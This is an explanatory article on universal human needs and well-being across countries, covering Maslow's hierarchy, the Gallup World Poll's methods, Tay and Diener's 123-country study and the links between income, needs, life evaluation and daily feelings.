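# Universal human needs and well-being around the world

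## What are universal needs, and how is well-being measured across countries?

Universal human needs are what every person must have to avoid harm or live well, in any society. Psychologists have drawn up short lists of them since at least the 1930s, and the lists overlap a good deal. They commonly include food, safety, close relationships, the respect of others, some skill, and some say over one's own life. For most of that time, nobody could check a list against more than a handful of countries. In 2005 the polling company Gallup began its World Poll, which asks people in most countries the same questions. In 2011 the psychologists Louis Tay and Ed Diener used answers from 123 of those countries in the study that most later work builds on.

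### Needs and wants

A need is something a person must have to avoid harm or live well, whether or not they want it. *What's the difference between wants and needs?* (Smith, 2009) gives the example of a child who needs zinc to stay healthy but cannot want it because she has never heard of it. It is just as common to want something without needing it. For example, someone may badly want a new phone even though nothing in their life will go wrong without one.

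Philosophers disagree about whether needs are what people require to survive, to avoid serious harm, or to flourish. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) gives a broad definition, in which needing something means that the quality of one's life depends on it in a certain way. The choice matters because a strict survival definition includes food but probably excludes friendship, and the psychologists' lists only make sense under a broad definition.

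To find out what people need, researchers look at need fulfilment (whether a person currently has a given thing) and ask whether people who have it fare better than those who lack it. Asking people what they want is not enough, because they can need things they do not want.

### Maslow's five needs

The best-known list comes from the American psychologist Abraham Maslow. Maslow (1943), in *A Theory of Human Motivation*, named five needs:

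- physiological needs, such as food and water
- safety, including order and predictability
- love, meaning affection and a place in a group
- esteem, which covers both self-respect and the respect of others
- self-actualization, the need to become what one is capable of becoming

Maslow called all five "basic needs". Survey researchers later narrowed that phrase to food and shelter, and it has that narrower meaning below. Maslow's 1954 book, *Motivation and Personality*, kept the five needs but renamed the third "belongingness and love".

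Prepotency turned the list into a theory. It is the claim that an unmet lower need dominates a person's motivation until it is more or less satisfied. Someone who lacks food, safety, love and esteem will most probably want food above the rest. They use their attention and memory to find it, and they imagine utopia as a place with plenty to eat. Once they eat regularly, hunger no longer dominates their behaviour and the need for safety takes its place, then love, and so on up the list.

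Maslow's hierarchy was less rigid than his reputation suggests. He thought a need could emerge before the one below it was fully satisfied. Using figures he called arbitrary, he imagined an average citizen who has satisfied 85 per cent of physiological needs, 70 per cent of safety needs, 50 per cent of love needs, 40 per cent of self-esteem needs and 10 per cent of the need for self-actualization. Most of the people he had worked with seemed to follow the order, but he listed exceptions, such as people who put self-esteem before love, artists who create despite deprivation, and martyrs who give up everything for an ideal. Long unemployment may also permanently lower a person's aspirations, so that they only ever want enough food. A man who gives up his job to keep his self-respect, and then starves for six months or so, may take the job back even if he loses his self-respect by doing so.

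Maslow admitted that the evidence for his theory was thin. He drew mainly on clinical experience and offered the theory as a framework for future research. He claimed that the five needs are more widely shared than the surface desires that differ between societies, but he declined to call the list universal. In a footnote, he left open whether everyone desires independence and freedom, which later theorists put at the centre of their lists.

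Maslow did not create the famous pyramid of needs. Bridgman, Cummings and Ballard (2019), in *Who Built Maslow's Pyramid?*, searched his publications and his archive in Akron, Ohio, and found no trace of one. The earliest published triangle they found, in a 1957 management book by Keith Davis, is a flight of steps leading up to a peak. They also blame the management theorist Douglas McGregor, not Maslow, for the idea that a need stops motivating people once they have satisfied it, but Maslow himself wrote in his 1943 paper that "a satisfied need is not a motivator".

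### Other lists, and the view that no list will do

Self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, has a shorter list of needs with no ranking. In *Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being*, Martela and Ryan (2023) describe its three "basic psychological needs" as autonomy (a sense of volition and self-direction), competence (a sense of mastery and effectiveness) and relatedness (a sense of mutually caring relationships). According to the theory, people in every culture need all three. Martela and Ryan consider the evidence for these needs relatively strong but say the exact number is open to debate.

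In 1989 Carol Ryff, another psychologist, asked instead what a person who functions well is like. Her answer has six dimensions: self-acceptance, good relations with others, autonomy, mastery of one's surroundings, purpose in life and personal growth. These describe a life that is going well rather than what a person needs to achieve one, but they overlap heavily with the lists of needs.

All such lists conflict with an older view, which has a cultural and a biological version. In the cultural version, people are happy when they get what their society has taught them to value, so what makes a good life in one place may contribute little to it in another. In the biological version, temperament sets each person's usual level of happiness, and circumstances change it only temporarily. The best-known evidence for the biological version came from David Lykken and Auke Tellegen in 1996. They compared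 identical and fraternal twins and estimated that genes account for about 80 per cent of the differences in the stable part of people's happiness. But their twins came from Minnesota, where few adults go hungry, so the estimate cannot show how hunger would affect happiness.

A large survey can test both versions. If culture determines which needs matter, meeting a given need should be associated with well-being in some regions but not others. If temperament determines well-being, the association should be weak everywhere.

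### What counts as well-being

Any such check requires a measure of well-being that does not assume the list is correct. Most researchers use subjective well-being, a person's own report of how life is going. It has three parts: life evaluation, positive feelings and negative feelings.

Life evaluation is a person's overall judgement of their own life. Surveys usually measure it with the Cantril ladder, which the social researcher Hadley Cantril published in 1965. The interviewer describes a ladder with steps numbered from 0 to 10, where the top step represents "the best possible life for you" and the bottom step "the worst possible life for you". The interviewer then asks on which step "you personally feel you stand at this time", and where the respondent expects to stand in about five years. Gallup points out that respondents set the ends of the scale themselves, using their own ideas of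 the best and worst life. The World Happiness Report ranks countries by their average step. The question mentions neither happiness nor satisfaction, which the report considers an advantage because it makes the question easy to translate.

To measure feelings, Gallup's interviewers ask, "Did you experience the following feelings during a lot of the day yesterday?" People answer yes or no for each feeling, including enjoyment, worry, sadness, stress and anger. Researchers score positive and negative feelings separately because people can have plenty of both in one day. Gallup's own index of positive experience also counts whether people felt well rested, smiled or laughed a lot, were treated with respect, and learned or did something interesting. The items on respect and learning are somewhat problematic because researchers also use them to measure whether people's needs for respect and mastery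 are met.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD, 2025) guidelines for national statistics offices divide well-being a little differently. They group positive and negative feelings under "affect" and add eudaimonia, the sense that one is living well, that what one does is worthwhile, and that one is competent and autonomous. Martela and Ryan would like statistics offices to measure psychological needs under this heading. That may be good advice for a statistics office, but a test of whether autonomy matters for well-being needs the narrower definition, which leaves out eudaimonia. Otherwise, autonomy would be part of the outcome it is supposed to predict.

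### How the Gallup World Poll works

Gallup asks people around the world the same core questions. Its poll covers more than 150 countries and areas, which together have over 98 per cent of the world's adults, according to Gallup's *Worldwide Research Methodology and Codebook* (2026). A typical national sample is about 1,000 people aged 15 or older.

Gallup interviews people in their homes in Africa, most of Asia, the former Soviet states and much of Latin America. It first divides the country by region or size of settlement and draws 100 to 125 small clusters of households at random. In each cluster, a supervisor chooses a starting address, and the interviewer moves to the right from there and visits every third household, trying each up to three times. A computer then picks one household member at random, and nobody else may take that person's place. The interview lasts about an hour. In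 North America, Western Europe, the richer parts of Asia and the Gulf states, Gallup has mostly relied on telephone interviews of about half an hour, dialling random numbers or working from a national list.

Gallup then gives more weight to answers from people in larger households, because someone living with five other adults had only a one-in-six chance of being selected once the interviewer reached the household, while someone living alone was certain to be. It also adjusts each sample to match the census on age, gender and, where the data are good enough, education or socioeconomic status. In India in 2023, 3,009 interviews in eleven languages gave a margin of error of 2.1 percentage points. For a sample of 1,000, the margin is about four points.

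Most questions have yes-or-no answers, a format Gallup prefers because people in different cultures use longer scales differently. But these answers leave out detail, such as whether someone who reported going without food did so once or every week.

The poll leaves out people in institutions and those in places that are too dangerous for interviewers or that interviewers can reach only on foot, by animal or by small boat. Gallup also warns that people under some authoritarian governments may give more positive answers than they believe. Gallup moved all interviewing to the telephone in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in 2023 it surveyed China over the web and mixed telephone with web answers in 26 other countries. These changes complicate comparisons over time, but they do not affect the 123-country study, which used earlier data.

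### Correlation, variance explained and the logarithm of income

A correlation, written r, measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. It ranges from −1 (a perfect line on which one falls as the other rises) through 0 (no straight-line relation) to 1 (a perfect line on which both rise together). The table shows five invented people, with the number of needs each has met out of six and their step on the ladder. The last column gives the step that the best-fitting straight line predicts from the number of needs met.

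| Person | Needs met | Ladder step | Predicted step |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 3.4 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 4.2 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 5.0 |
| D | 4 | 5 | 5.8 |
| E | 5 | 7 | 6.6 |

The correlation here is 0.8. If we knew nothing about people's needs and guessed the average step, 5, for everybody, the squared errors would add up to 10. Guessing from the line instead reduces the total to 3.6. Knowing about needs therefore removes 6.4 of the original 10, so it explains 64 per cent of the variance, written R² = 0.64. With a single predictor, R² is the correlation squared (0.8 × 0.8), but the same comparison of squared errors also works with several predictors.

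Gallup reports a correlation of 0.73 between countries' scores on its life evaluation index and the logarithm of their GDP per person, which accounts for about 53 per cent of the variance in scores. Figures for individuals are usually far lower, because one person's answer also depends on temperament, luck and last night's sleep, and much of that cancels out in the average of a thousand people. A modest R² among individuals is therefore consistent with a large one among countries. Explaining variance in this sense does not establish causation. The World Happiness Report accounts for more than three-quarters of the variation in life evaluation across countries and years with six factors, including income, healthy life expectancy and having someone to count on, but it cautions that these are correlations and that health and life evaluation affect each other.

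Such calculations use the logarithm of income. Gallup asks for a household's income before tax, including wages, farming and money from relatives elsewhere, and converts it into "international dollars" that buy roughly the same amount everywhere. An extra $1,000 a year makes a large difference to a household that lives on $1,000 and very little to one that lives on $100,000. Equal steps up the ladder tend to go with equal percentage rises in income, and logarithms turn equal percentage rises into equal distances. In base 10, incomes of $1,000, $10,000 and $100,000 become 3, 4 and 5. Logarithms also keep a few very large incomes from having too much influence on the fitted line.

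Suppose that each doubling of income went with a rise of 0.3 steps on the ladder. Going from $1,000 to $2,000 would then bring the same gain as going from $50,000 to $100,000, with a fiftieth of the extra money. If income is plotted in plain dollars, this relation looks like a curve that flattens out, which is easy to misread as proof that money stops mattering above some level.

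## What did the test in 123 countries find?

In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Tay and Diener compared 60,865 people's reports of six needs with their reports of well-being. People with more needs met rated their lives higher and reported more positive and fewer negative feelings from the previous day. Food and shelter were most strongly linked to how people rated their lives, while respect and social support were most strongly linked to how much they enjoyed the previous day. Together, the six needs explained less than half of the differences in well-being between people.

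Diener explained the reason for the test in a University of Illinois statement, *Researchers look for ingredients of happiness around the world*. He said that psychology students all learn Maslow's theory but rarely hear about any research that supports it.

### Who was in the sample

Gallup surveyed 155 countries between 2005 and 2010. Tay and Diener used data from 123 of them, which together hold 66 per cent of the world's population. Their sample averaged just under 500 people per country, about half of what Gallup usually collects.

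The probable reason is that Gallup asked relatively few people some of the questions. The data file that Gallup (2013) released for 2005 to 2012 covers about 1.1 million interviews, but only 160,059 (15 per cent) include an answer to a question about work that is part of the measure of mastery. A question about choosing how to spend one's day, which is part of the measure of autonomy, has 298,242 answers. It is hard to score people on all six needs if they lack an answer to one of these questions.

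The question about work begins "In your work", so people without a job probably couldn't answer it. If so, the sample has too few unemployed people, pensioners and people who look after a home without pay. The direction of the effect on the results is hard to predict. Unemployed people often have several unmet needs and low well-being, so leaving them out may make the link between needs and well-being look weaker than it is.

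The worldwide figures also do not give every person equal weight. Gallup draws samples of similar size in most countries, regardless of population, and aims for at least 2,000 people only in very large ones such as China and Russia. Its weights are meant for calculations within a single country. Unless researchers correct for population when they pool the samples, one Estonian counts as much as several hundred Indians, and the result describes the average country better than the average person.

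### Fourteen questions for six needs

Tay and Diener measured each need with two or three of Gallup's existing questions.

| Need | What a person had to report |
|---|---|
| Basic needs | Enough money for food, enough money for shelter, and no hunger, all in the past twelve months |
| Safety | Feeling safe when walking alone; no theft and no assault in the past twelve months |
| Social support | Having someone to count on in an emergency; feeling love yesterday |
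| Respect | Respectful treatment yesterday; pride in something |
| Mastery | Learning something yesterday; a chance to do what they do best at work |
| Autonomy | Choosing how they spent their time yesterday; freedom to choose what to do with their life |

The first four needs resemble the lower four levels of Maslow's hierarchy, while mastery and autonomy are closer to the competence and autonomy of self-determination theory. None of the questions was directly about self-actualization. Diener seems to have meant mastery and autonomy when he spoke of self-actualization in the university's statement.

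A need counted as met only if the person answered every question about it favourably. Someone who could pay for food and housing all year but went hungry once counted as having unmet basic needs. Someone whom everybody treated well but who had nothing to be proud of counted as lacking respect. The rule is easy to apply in any country, but it groups together people in very different situations, which probably weakens the correlations.

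It is also strict, because a person must pass all fourteen questions. Only about 9 per cent of Tay and Diener's sample did, although most people give the favourable answer to any one question. In Gallup's file, 85 per cent of respondents said that they were treated with respect throughout the previous day, 73 per cent that they could do what they do best at work, and 70 per cent that they had been able to choose how they spent their time. The International Household Survey Network (IHSN) catalogue of Gallup's questions shows that 79 per cent had not run short of money for shelter in the past year. These are raw counts, not estimates for the world's population. If 80 per cent of people passed each question and the answers were unrelated, about 4 per cent would pass all fourteen. The share in the sample was higher, as people who give a good answer to one question tend to give good answers to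 the rest.

The test measured the three parts of well-being described earlier. Life evaluation was the step on the Cantril ladder where people placed their present life. Two questions measured positive feelings by asking whether people had felt enjoyment and whether they had smiled or laughed a lot the day before. Negative feelings included worry, sadness and anger.

### How strongly each need goes with well-being

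Across the whole sample, basic needs correlated with life evaluation at 0.31, and respect correlated with positive feelings at 0.36. Safety correlated weakly with all three parts of well-being.

A correlation of 0.31 looks small, but here one of the two quantities is a plain yes or no, and such a correlation translates directly into a gap between two averages. Suppose that 70 per cent of people have their basic needs met and that the standard deviation of ladder scores, the usual measure of how widely scores spread around their average, is 2 steps. The gap between the averages is then the correlation times the standard deviation, divided by the square root of 0.7 × 0.3:

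0.31 × 2 / 0.458 ≈ 1.35 steps

On these assumed figures, people with enough food and shelter would stand more than one step higher than people without them, a substantial difference on an eleven-point scale.

The weak result for safety is surprising, because Maslow placed safety just above food in his hierarchy. The questions may partly explain it. The need counts as unmet after a single theft in the past year, even if the person has felt secure since, and people with more possessions have more to steal. Safety presumably matters most in the dangerous places that the poll leaves out. The finding shows that ordinary crime and fear of crime are poor predictors of well-being in countries that Gallup can survey, but it provides little evidence about war.

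### Dividing the credit between needs

Tay and Diener put all six needs into one model for each part of well-being. Together, the needs accounted for 13 per cent of the variance in life evaluation, 23 per cent in positive feelings and 10 per cent in negative feelings.

It is harder to say how much of this belongs to each need. People who have enough to eat are also more likely to have other needs met, so respect or social support also predicts some of what basic needs predict. Squaring each correlation and adding up the results would work if needs were unrelated, but here it would count the shared part more than once.

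Tay and Diener measured how much R² rose when each need was added to the model, averaged over every possible order of adding the needs. They averaged because the order affects the result. The first need added gets credit for everything it shares with the others, while the last gets credit only for what none of the others can predict. They ran the analysis with relaimpo, a free software package that the statistician Ulrike Grömping introduced in *Relative Importance for Linear Regression in R*.

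Two needs are enough to see how it works. Say that basic needs have a correlation of 0.31 with life evaluation, that a second need has a correlation of 0.18 with it, and that the two needs have a correlation of 0.15 with each other. (The last figure is an assumption for the sake of the example.) With two predictors, the total variance explained is

R² = (0.31² + 0.18² − 2 × 0.31 × 0.18 × 0.15) / (1 − 0.15²) ≈ 0.114

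Adding the two squares gives 0.129, which is too high because of the overlap. If basic needs enter first, they explain 0.31² = 0.096, and the second need adds the remaining 0.018. If the second need enters first, it explains 0.18² = 0.032, which leaves 0.082 for basic needs.

| Order of entry | Basic needs | Second need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic needs first | 0.096 | 0.018 | 0.114 |
| Second need first | 0.082 | 0.032 | 0.114 |
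| Average | 0.089 | 0.025 | 0.114 |
| Share of the total | 78% | 22% | 100% |

Six needs can be added to the model in 720 different orders. The computer does not have to go through them one by one, as Grömping (2007) explains in *Estimators of Relative Importance in Linear Regression Based on Variance Decomposition*. What a need adds depends only on which needs are already in the model, not on the order in which they were added. There are 32 possible sets of the other five needs, so each need has 32 contributions to average, and 64 models are enough to calculate them all. The average gives more weight to contributions that more of the 720 orders produce.

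The statisticians Lindeman, Merenda and Gold proposed this averaging in 1980, and researchers in other fields have since reinvented it several times. Some arrived at it from game theory, where the formula is called the Shapley value. It divides a team's winnings among its players according to what each adds to every possible smaller team.

### What each need contributes

The next table gives the largest shares that Tay and Diener found. The last column multiplies each share by the total to show how much of all the variation between people is associated with that need.

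| Part of well-being | Explained by all six needs | Largest shares of the explained part | As a share of all variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life evaluation | 13% | Basic needs 63% | 8% |
| Positive feelings | 23% | Respect 36%, social support 24% | 8% and 6% |
| Negative feelings | 10% | Respect, basic needs and autonomy, about 25% each | 2 to 3% each |

The needs together explain 13 per cent of the variance in how people judge their lives. Food and shelter account for 63 per cent of that, or about 8 per cent of the total variance, and the other five needs account for about 5 per cent. The remaining 87 per cent reflects factors outside the model or noise in the answers. Respect explains about as much of the variance in positive feelings (36 per cent of 23 per cent) as food and shelter do in life evaluation. Its share is smaller only because the other needs explain much more of the variance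 in positive feelings.

Basic needs overlap less with the other needs in explaining life evaluation than respect does in explaining positive feelings. Basic needs alone would explain about 10 per cent of the variance in life evaluation (0.31 squared), and they still account for 8 per cent when credit is divided among all the needs. Respect alone would explain 13 per cent of the variance in positive feelings, but its share also drops to 8 per cent. People who feel respected also tend to have company, learn things and choose how they spend their time, and it is hard to tell from their answers which of these goes with the enjoyment.

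Tay and Diener found the same broad pattern after accounting for household income, and meeting needs was associated with higher well-being in every region of the world.

### How far to trust the shares

*Understanding and Using the Relative Importance Measures Based on Orthogonalization and Reallocation* (2025) still describes averaging over orders as one of the most plausible methods of its kind. But Grömping (2015), in *Variable importance in regression models*, reviewed these methods and concluded that none has a convincing theoretical basis, although some are useful for a crude assessment when there is no good theory of the subject.

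A need can get a share of the explained variance simply because it is correlated with other needs. Suppose a need has a correlation of 0.5 with basic needs but adds nothing to the prediction of life evaluation once basic needs are known. It improves the prediction if it is entered first but not if it is entered second, so the average gives it 12.5 per cent of the explained variance. The method tends to even out the shares of related needs, so a small share is weak evidence that a need matters in its own right.

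Whether this is a fault depends on what causes what. Suppose that hunger makes people miserable only because others look down on the hungry. Basic needs would then add nothing to a model that already included respect, but they would deserve some credit, because feeding people would still cheer them up. Suppose instead that people who lose others' respect also lose their jobs and then go hungry, but that hunger itself doesn't affect their mood. Basic needs would then deserve no credit. Both cases can produce the same correlations. Grömping makes this point with two causal diagrams and regards the evening-out as a sensible precaution when nobody knows which diagram is right.

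None of this undermines the main result for life evaluation, since 63 per cent is far more than any other need could have. But for negative feelings, the shares for respect, basic needs and autonomy are too close to rank reliably.

### People with no needs met and people with all six

Tay and Diener also compared the 1,730 people who had none of the six needs met with the 5,385 who had all of them met.

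| | No needs met | All six met |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 1,730 | 5,385 |
| Ladder step 0 to 5 | 82% | 32% |
| Ladder step 6 to 8 | 17% | 54% |
| Ladder step 9 or 10 | 1% | 14% |
| Both positive feelings yesterday | 17% | 89% |

These differences are very large for a set of needs that explains 13 per cent of the variance in one outcome and 23 per cent in the other. Both results can hold because the differences compare people with all six needs met to people with none, and these two groups make up only 12 per cent of the sample, while the variance figures cover everyone. The rest have between one and five needs met, so most people differ from each other by only a need or two, and everything else that affects their answers easily hides the difference. Knowing which of the six needs a person has met reduces our typical error in guessing their ladder step by only about 7 per cent.

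A rough calculation shows that even a small R² should produce a large gap between people with no needs met and people with all six met. An R² of 0.13 means a correlation of 0.36 (its square root) between people's actual steps on the ladder and the steps that the model predicts from their needs. People whose predicted step is one standard deviation above the average prediction therefore tend to be 0.36 standard deviations above average on the ladder. The people with no needs met are roughly the bottom 3 per cent of the sample, and those with all six met are the top 9 per cent. If need fulfilment followed a bell curve, the averages of these two groups would be about 4.1 standard deviations apart, so the expected gap on the ladder is 0.36 times that, or about 1.5 standard deviations. In the sample, 82 per cent of people with no needs met and 32 per cent of those with all six met were on the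 lower steps. If the scores in each group also follow a bell curve, this corresponds to a gap of about 1.3 standard deviations, which is close to the expected size but slightly smaller.

### Are met needs necessary or sufficient?

A condition is necessary for a good life if nobody has a good life without it, and sufficient if everybody who meets it has a good life. Survey results rarely fit either definition strictly, because people misunderstand questions or answer on unusual days, but some results in this comparison come close.

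Having at least some needs met looks almost necessary for a very high life evaluation, as only 1 per cent of people with no needs met (about 17 of 1,730) chose step 9 or 10. But even having all six needs met is far from sufficient. Only 14 per cent of people in that group chose the top two steps, and nearly a third chose step 5 or below. More people with all six needs met (about 1,700) than with none met (about 1,400) were on those lower steps, because the first group is three times as large.

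For positive feelings, the pattern is nearly the reverse. Meeting all six needs is nearly sufficient, since 89 per cent of people who met them had both enjoyed themselves and smiled or laughed a lot the day before. Meeting any of them is not strictly necessary, because 17 per cent of people with no needs met had also done both. The 89 per cent figure may somewhat overstate the link, however, because several of the questions about needs are also about how the previous day went.

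The later study *Happiest People Revisited* (Diener, Seligman, Choi and colleagues, 2018) picked out the happiest people in a world sample and looked for what set them apart from average and unhappy people. This is a good way to look for necessary conditions, since almost all of the happiest people should meet them. Basic needs and social resources were two of the main ingredients, and a few characteristics seemed virtually necessary, but none of them guaranteed happiness. The happiest people were also more likely than averagely happy people to live in societies where well-being was high, so happiness may depend partly on the people around someone, as well as on whether their own needs are met.

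Neither study shows that each of the six needs is indispensable. The 1,730 people at the bottom of Tay and Diener's sample had none of the six met, and their scores would be about as low if only two or three of the needs mattered. To find out whether a particular need, such as safety or mastery, is necessary, researchers would have to study people for whom only that need is unmet.

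## Why do material needs go with life evaluation and psychosocial needs with daily feelings?

A year before the 123-country study, Diener, Ng, Harter and colleagues found much the same split using income. In *Wealth and Happiness Across the World* (2010), they reported that richer people rate their lives much higher than poorer people do but enjoyed the previous day only slightly more. Enjoyment was associated mainly with psychosocial needs, meaning social support, respect, mastery and autonomy taken together. The same data suggest that food and shelter only partly explain why money is associated with high life evaluation. Aspirations, which are learned desires for goods or a standard of living beyond what people need, also seem to be part of the reason.

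### Income and feelings in 132 countries

Diener, Ng and colleagues used data from the first wave of the Gallup World Poll, which surveyed up to 136,839 people in 132 countries in 2005 and 2006. About a quarter of them had unmet basic needs, according to Live Science's *U.S. Is Richest Nation, But Not Happiest*. The researchers added their predictors in steps and recorded how much each step improved the prediction of well-being.

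The logarithm of household income accounted for 19 per cent of the variance in life evaluation but only 3 per cent of that in positive feelings. Psychosocial needs accounted for 20 per cent of the variance in positive feelings. The income figures correspond to correlations of about 0.44 with life evaluation and 0.17 with positive feelings. Someone whose log income is one standard deviation above average would therefore stand about one step higher than the average person on the life evaluation ladder, but would be only slightly more likely to have enjoyed the previous day.

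### Needs or aspirations?

Money improves people's lives in more ways than by feeding and housing them. Unmet basic needs do not account for most of the link between income and life evaluation, and the link is not weak in rich countries, where few people go hungry.

Diener, Ng and colleagues looked for what carries the link from income to life evaluation. Something can carry it if richer people have more of it, and if people who have more of it rate their lives higher than others with the same income. Two candidates carried more of the link than unmet basic needs did. One was whether people were satisfied with their standard of living, and the other was whether they had a television, a computer and internet access at home. The World Database of Happiness, an archive of survey findings, lists these figures from the study:

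| Predictor of life evaluation | Correlation on its own | Coefficient with all predictors entered |
|---|---|---|
| Household income (log) | 0.44 | 0.07 |
| National income per person | 0.44 | 0.22 |
| Satisfaction with standard of living | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Television, computer and internet | 0.39 | 0.10 |

The last column shows how many standard deviations the ladder score rises when a predictor rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. The full model also included basic needs, psychosocial needs and income relative to other people in the country. The figure for household income drops from 0.44 to 0.07, so most of household income's link with life evaluation overlaps with the other predictors.

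This result favours aspirations as an explanation because hardly anyone needed a computer in 2005 to avoid harm, and because satisfaction with a standard of living depends on what a person hoped for as well as what they have. The result also follows partly from how basic needs are scored. Three quarters of the sample had their basic needs met, so a measure of basic needs cannot explain why a surgeon might rate her life higher than a shop assistant does if both eat every day.

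Satisfaction with one's standard of living, however, is itself a judgement about one's life, so it may predict the ladder score partly because contented people answer both questions favourably. Owning a television or computer may also indicate wealth that people don't report when Gallup asks about income. In the World Database of Happiness, television ownership has a correlation of 0.61 with the average ladder score across 164 countries, and still 0.43 among countries with similar incomes. But changes in ownership between 2006 and 2013 had a correlation of only 0.13 with changes in the ladder score. That correlation would probably be larger if televisions themselves made people rate their lives higher.

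The 63 per cent share for basic needs in the 123-country study now seems less likely to reflect food and shelter alone. The model did not include possessions or satisfaction with living standards. People who never run short of money for food also tend to own more, so the share for basic needs includes whatever those possessions contribute.

### Does money matter less in rich countries?

Diener, Ng and colleagues found a slightly stronger link between income and life evaluation in rich countries than in poor ones, the opposite of what a theory based only on basic needs predicts. An earlier study of 39 nations, *Cross-Cultural Variations in Predictors of Life Satisfaction* by Oishi, Diener and colleagues, found that financial satisfaction was more closely linked to life satisfaction in poorer nations than in richer ones. The two results aren't directly comparable, because people can be satisfied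 with a small income or dissatisfied with a large one.

The largest recent analysis supports neither direction. Oparina, Clark and Layard (2026), in *The Easterlin Paradox at 50*, used 1.5 million interviews from 158 countries between 2009 and 2019. Comparing people in the same country, they found that doubling a household's income goes with the following rise on the ladder:

| Country group (World Bank) | Rise in ladder steps per doubling of income |
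|---|---|
| Low income | 0.26 |
| Lower-middle income | 0.36 |
| Upper-middle income | 0.37 |
| High income | 0.31 |

The rise in life evaluation with income is smallest in the poorest countries, where a theory based on basic needs predicts the largest. The link is slightly stronger in rich countries, but it does not keep strengthening as countries get richer, so it is only weak support for an explanation based on aspirations. The safer conclusion is that proportional increases in income go with similar gains in life evaluation nearly everywhere.

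Live Science reported that life evaluation rose most steeply among the poorest people and nations. This is consistent with the table, because if life evaluation rises by the same amount with each doubling of income, it rises more per dollar at low incomes.

Researchers still disagree about whether well-being ever stops rising with income. Stevenson and Wolfers (2013), in *Subjective Well-Being and Income*, tried several definitions of basic needs and found no income at which it stops, either between countries or within them. *Happiness, income satiation and turning points around the world*, a 2018 analysis that fitted separate lines to different ranges of income, put that point at $95,000 for life evaluation and $60,000 to $75,000 for feelings. The point was higher in richer regions. Needs don't easily explain this difference, because a person needs about as much food in a rich region as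 in a poor one, but it makes sense if people want more when those around them have more.

### Costa Rica, Russia and South Korea

If income goes with life evaluation and psychosocial needs go with enjoyment, some countries should rank very differently on life evaluation than on enjoyment. The United States had the highest income in the 2010 study but ranked sixteenth on life evaluation and twenty-sixth on positive feelings. Denmark ranked first on life evaluation and seventh on positive feelings.

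Costa Rica did much better than its middling income would suggest, which Diener attributed partly to the quality of people's relationships. By contrast, Russia and South Korea scored substantially lower on psychosocial needs and positive feelings than on income.

Gallup (2010) scored South Korea at 6.9 for daily experience and Paraguay, a much poorer country, at 8.3. The comparison is not entirely fair, because Gallup's index includes the items on respect and learning. Gallup also classed a slightly larger share of people as "thriving" in Paraguay than in South Korea, based on their ladder answers (32 per cent against 28), so income does not fully determine how a country's people judge their lives either.

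Three countries chosen because they are striking are not a fair test of the theory, and people in Latin America may simply be more willing than Koreans to report good feelings. Comparisons within one country avoid this difference in reporting. In a 2010 sample of 1,100 South Koreans, log income was more strongly linked to the ladder than to the balance of good and bad feelings, according to the World Database of Happiness.

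### Why income matters in one analysis and hardly at all in another

Tay and Diener reported two results about income that seem to contradict each other. In one analysis, income barely improved the prediction of life evaluation once the six needs were in the model. In the other, adding income raised R² from 0.13 to 0.22, and income accounted for 55 per cent of the explained variance.

The order of entry explains some of the difference. Income's 55 per cent is an average over every order and amounts to about 0.12 of all variance (0.55 × 0.22). If income had always entered last, its share would have been only what it adds to the needs, 0.22 − 0.13 = 0.09. If it had always entered first, its share might have been about 0.19, provided the sample resembled the one from 2010. The order can therefore change income's share a good deal, but even when income enters last, it explains 9 per cent of the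 variance, which is much more than almost nothing.

The rest of the explanation is that Tay and Diener centred income within countries in the analysis where it added so little. They subtracted the country's average from each household's log income, so the result showed only how rich or poor the household was by local standards. Four invented households illustrate the effect.

| Household | Income | Log income | Log income minus country average | Ladder step |
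|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, poor country | $1,000 | 3 | −0.5 | 4 |
| B, poor country | $10,000 | 4 | +0.5 | 5 |
| C, rich country | $10,000 | 4 | −0.5 | 6 |
| D, rich country | $100,000 | 5 | +0.5 | 7 |

Log income explains 90 per cent of the variance in these four ladder steps, but only 20 per cent once it is centred. B and C earn the same amount, but centring makes B look well off and C look poor. It also gives A and C the same income value, so centred income cannot explain why C stands two steps higher than A.

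Real data have the same feature on a smaller scale. Oparina and colleagues report figures in which ladder scores have a standard deviation of about 2.4 among individuals and 1.1 among country averages. Squaring the ratio suggests that roughly a fifth of all the variance lies between countries, and centred income can explain none of it. Within a country, doubling a household's income goes with a ladder score about 0.3 steps higher, a real but small difference compared with a standard deviation of more than 2. Much of that difference also overlaps with whether the household can afford food and shelter.

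Tay and Diener's results therefore address different questions. Learning that a Kenyan earns more than other Kenyans barely improves a guess at her ladder step if we already know which needs she has met. Learning a person's income improves the guess a lot if we don't know which country they live in, largely because income indicates whether they live somewhere like Kenya or somewhere like Denmark.

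This makes it hard to attribute the 55 per cent to household income itself, since Denmark and Kenya differ in more than income. When Oparina and colleagues related countries' average ladder scores to national income, allowing for social support, healthy life expectancy, freedom, generosity and corruption cut the income coefficient from 0.62 to 0.35. The coefficient fell from 1.14 to 0.22 in high-income countries, where it was no longer distinguishable from zero, but only from 0.52 to 0.37 in low-income countries, where it remained significant.

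National income may affect well-being through these conditions, for example by paying for hospitals, or the conditions may help countries grow rich. It isn't possible to tell which from the Gallup data. The estimates for the separate groups are also too imprecise to show that rich and poor countries differ. But social support and freedom clearly go with life evaluation across countries, so psychosocial conditions matter for more than feelings.

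### Later tests

The difference between the ladder and feelings is even clearer in national averages. For 135 countries surveyed between 2005 and 2011, the World Database of Happiness lists a correlation of 0.79 between average household income and the average ladder score. Income's correlation with positive feelings was 0.26, and its correlation with negative feelings, −0.08, was too small to distinguish from zero.

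Yin, Lepinteur and colleagues (2021), in *Life Satisfaction and the Human Development Index Across the World*, found almost the same pattern with a broader measure of material progress, the United Nations' Human Development Index, which combines national income, life expectancy and schooling. In data from 155 countries between 2005 and 2018, a country one standard deviation higher on the index scored 0.78 standard deviations higher on the ladder, 0.31 higher on positive feelings and 0.18 lower on negative feelings. The link with negative feelings became statistically insignificant after controls for age, sex and culture. Of the three components, income had the strongest link to well-being on average.

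In these national figures, income is much more closely related to the ladder than to daily feelings, even though averaging across a country largely removes the effects of chance events such as a headache or a late bus. Such events therefore can't be the only reason feelings are harder to predict.

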